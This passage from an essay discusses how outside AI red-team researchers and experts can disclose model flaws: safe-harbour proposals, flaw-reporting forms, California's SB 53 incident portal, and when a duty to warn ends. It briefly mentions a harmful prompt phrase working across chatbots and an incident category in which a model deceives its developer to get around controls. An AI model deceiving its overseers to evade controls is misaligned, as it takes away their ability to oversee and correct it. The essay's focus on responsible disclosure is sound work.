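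The order does not help the mathematicians who worry about the pace of AI. They can speak to officials and the public from the start, because no developer can fix that problem alone and there is no secret to protect.

### Routes for outsiders

An outside researcher who tests a chatbot for flaws may break the company's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described how companies' rules against misuse also prohibited much honest safety research. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. Some researchers responded by choosing safer subjects or showing their most sensitive results only to friends. Researchers also had no settled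 norm on whether to notify a company before publishing.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, and the company could not be the sole judge of good faith. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or nonprofits approve them in advance or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

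Progress since then has been patchy. OpenAI widened its own safe harbour after seeing a draft of the proposal. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Companies that join promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if somebody else does. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging honest security researchers may not cover all AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that some common testing techniques may not breach American copyright law, but researchers did not get the exemption they wanted.

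These risks can excuse a researcher from running a test that would get her banned. They are a much weaker excuse for hiding a dangerous flaw she has already found, particularly if she can report it anonymously. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and only three allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, the AI Incident Database's and that of CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that the forms existed.

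The survey also found that organisations rarely pass reports on to others who need them, so an expert who tells one company may not have done enough. If her phrase works on five companies' chatbots and she tells only one company, she can't assume it will tell its rivals, and the other four chatbots may stay dangerous. Longpre and colleagues have built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers, security centres and incident databases. It has six required fields and allows anonymity. If such forms become common, telling everyone affected will take little more effort than telling one company, so experts will have less excuse for telling only one.

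In California, anyone can also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must accept such reports under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting reports confidentially. A report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law also requires developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new frontier model.

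The official route is narrow. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A phrase that could help someone make a weapon would not qualify until the weapon had hurt people, and a forecast would not qualify at all. The office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. An expert who uses the portal should keep a copy of her report and tell someone else too, because she may never learn whether anybody read it.

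### After nobody acts

Warnings about AI often change nothing. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Royal Society's only response to its fellows' alarm, if it responded at all, was a conference about mathematics. If experts had to keep warning until they succeeded, most would never be free of the duty.

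A more reasonable test is that an expert has done enough once the people who could act have the evidence in a form they can use, and she could not improve their chances much more without a large sacrifice. Sending one email does not meet this test. Our geologist should wait at the dam for the police, and if they don't come, she should ring again or try the village directly, though she doesn't have to keep trying indefinitely.

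Her next duty depends on why the minister did not act. If he never saw her letter, she should find a better way to reach him. If he saw it but did not believe it, she might bring a colleague from another field or answer his advisers' objection. If he believed it but fears annoying an AI company, a parliamentary committee may be a better audience. If he understood the evidence, consulted others and decided that the risk was worth taking, she has met her duty to warn. She may still think the decision terrible and campaign against it, as any citizen may. But if he hides the danger from the people who will bear it, her duty continues, because they have not been warned.

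An expert who has done enough can go back to her own work, but the duty can return if she finds new evidence or if a new government takes office unaware of what she told the last one. If a younger colleague is starting from scratch, the expert can pass on her evidence and explain which officials replied. If she turns out to have been wrong, she should say so. The mathematician who asked her MP for a laboratory test told him that a negative result would lower her estimate. If the government runs the test and finds that current AI systems do not help with the laboratory work, she should write to him again with her lower estimate.
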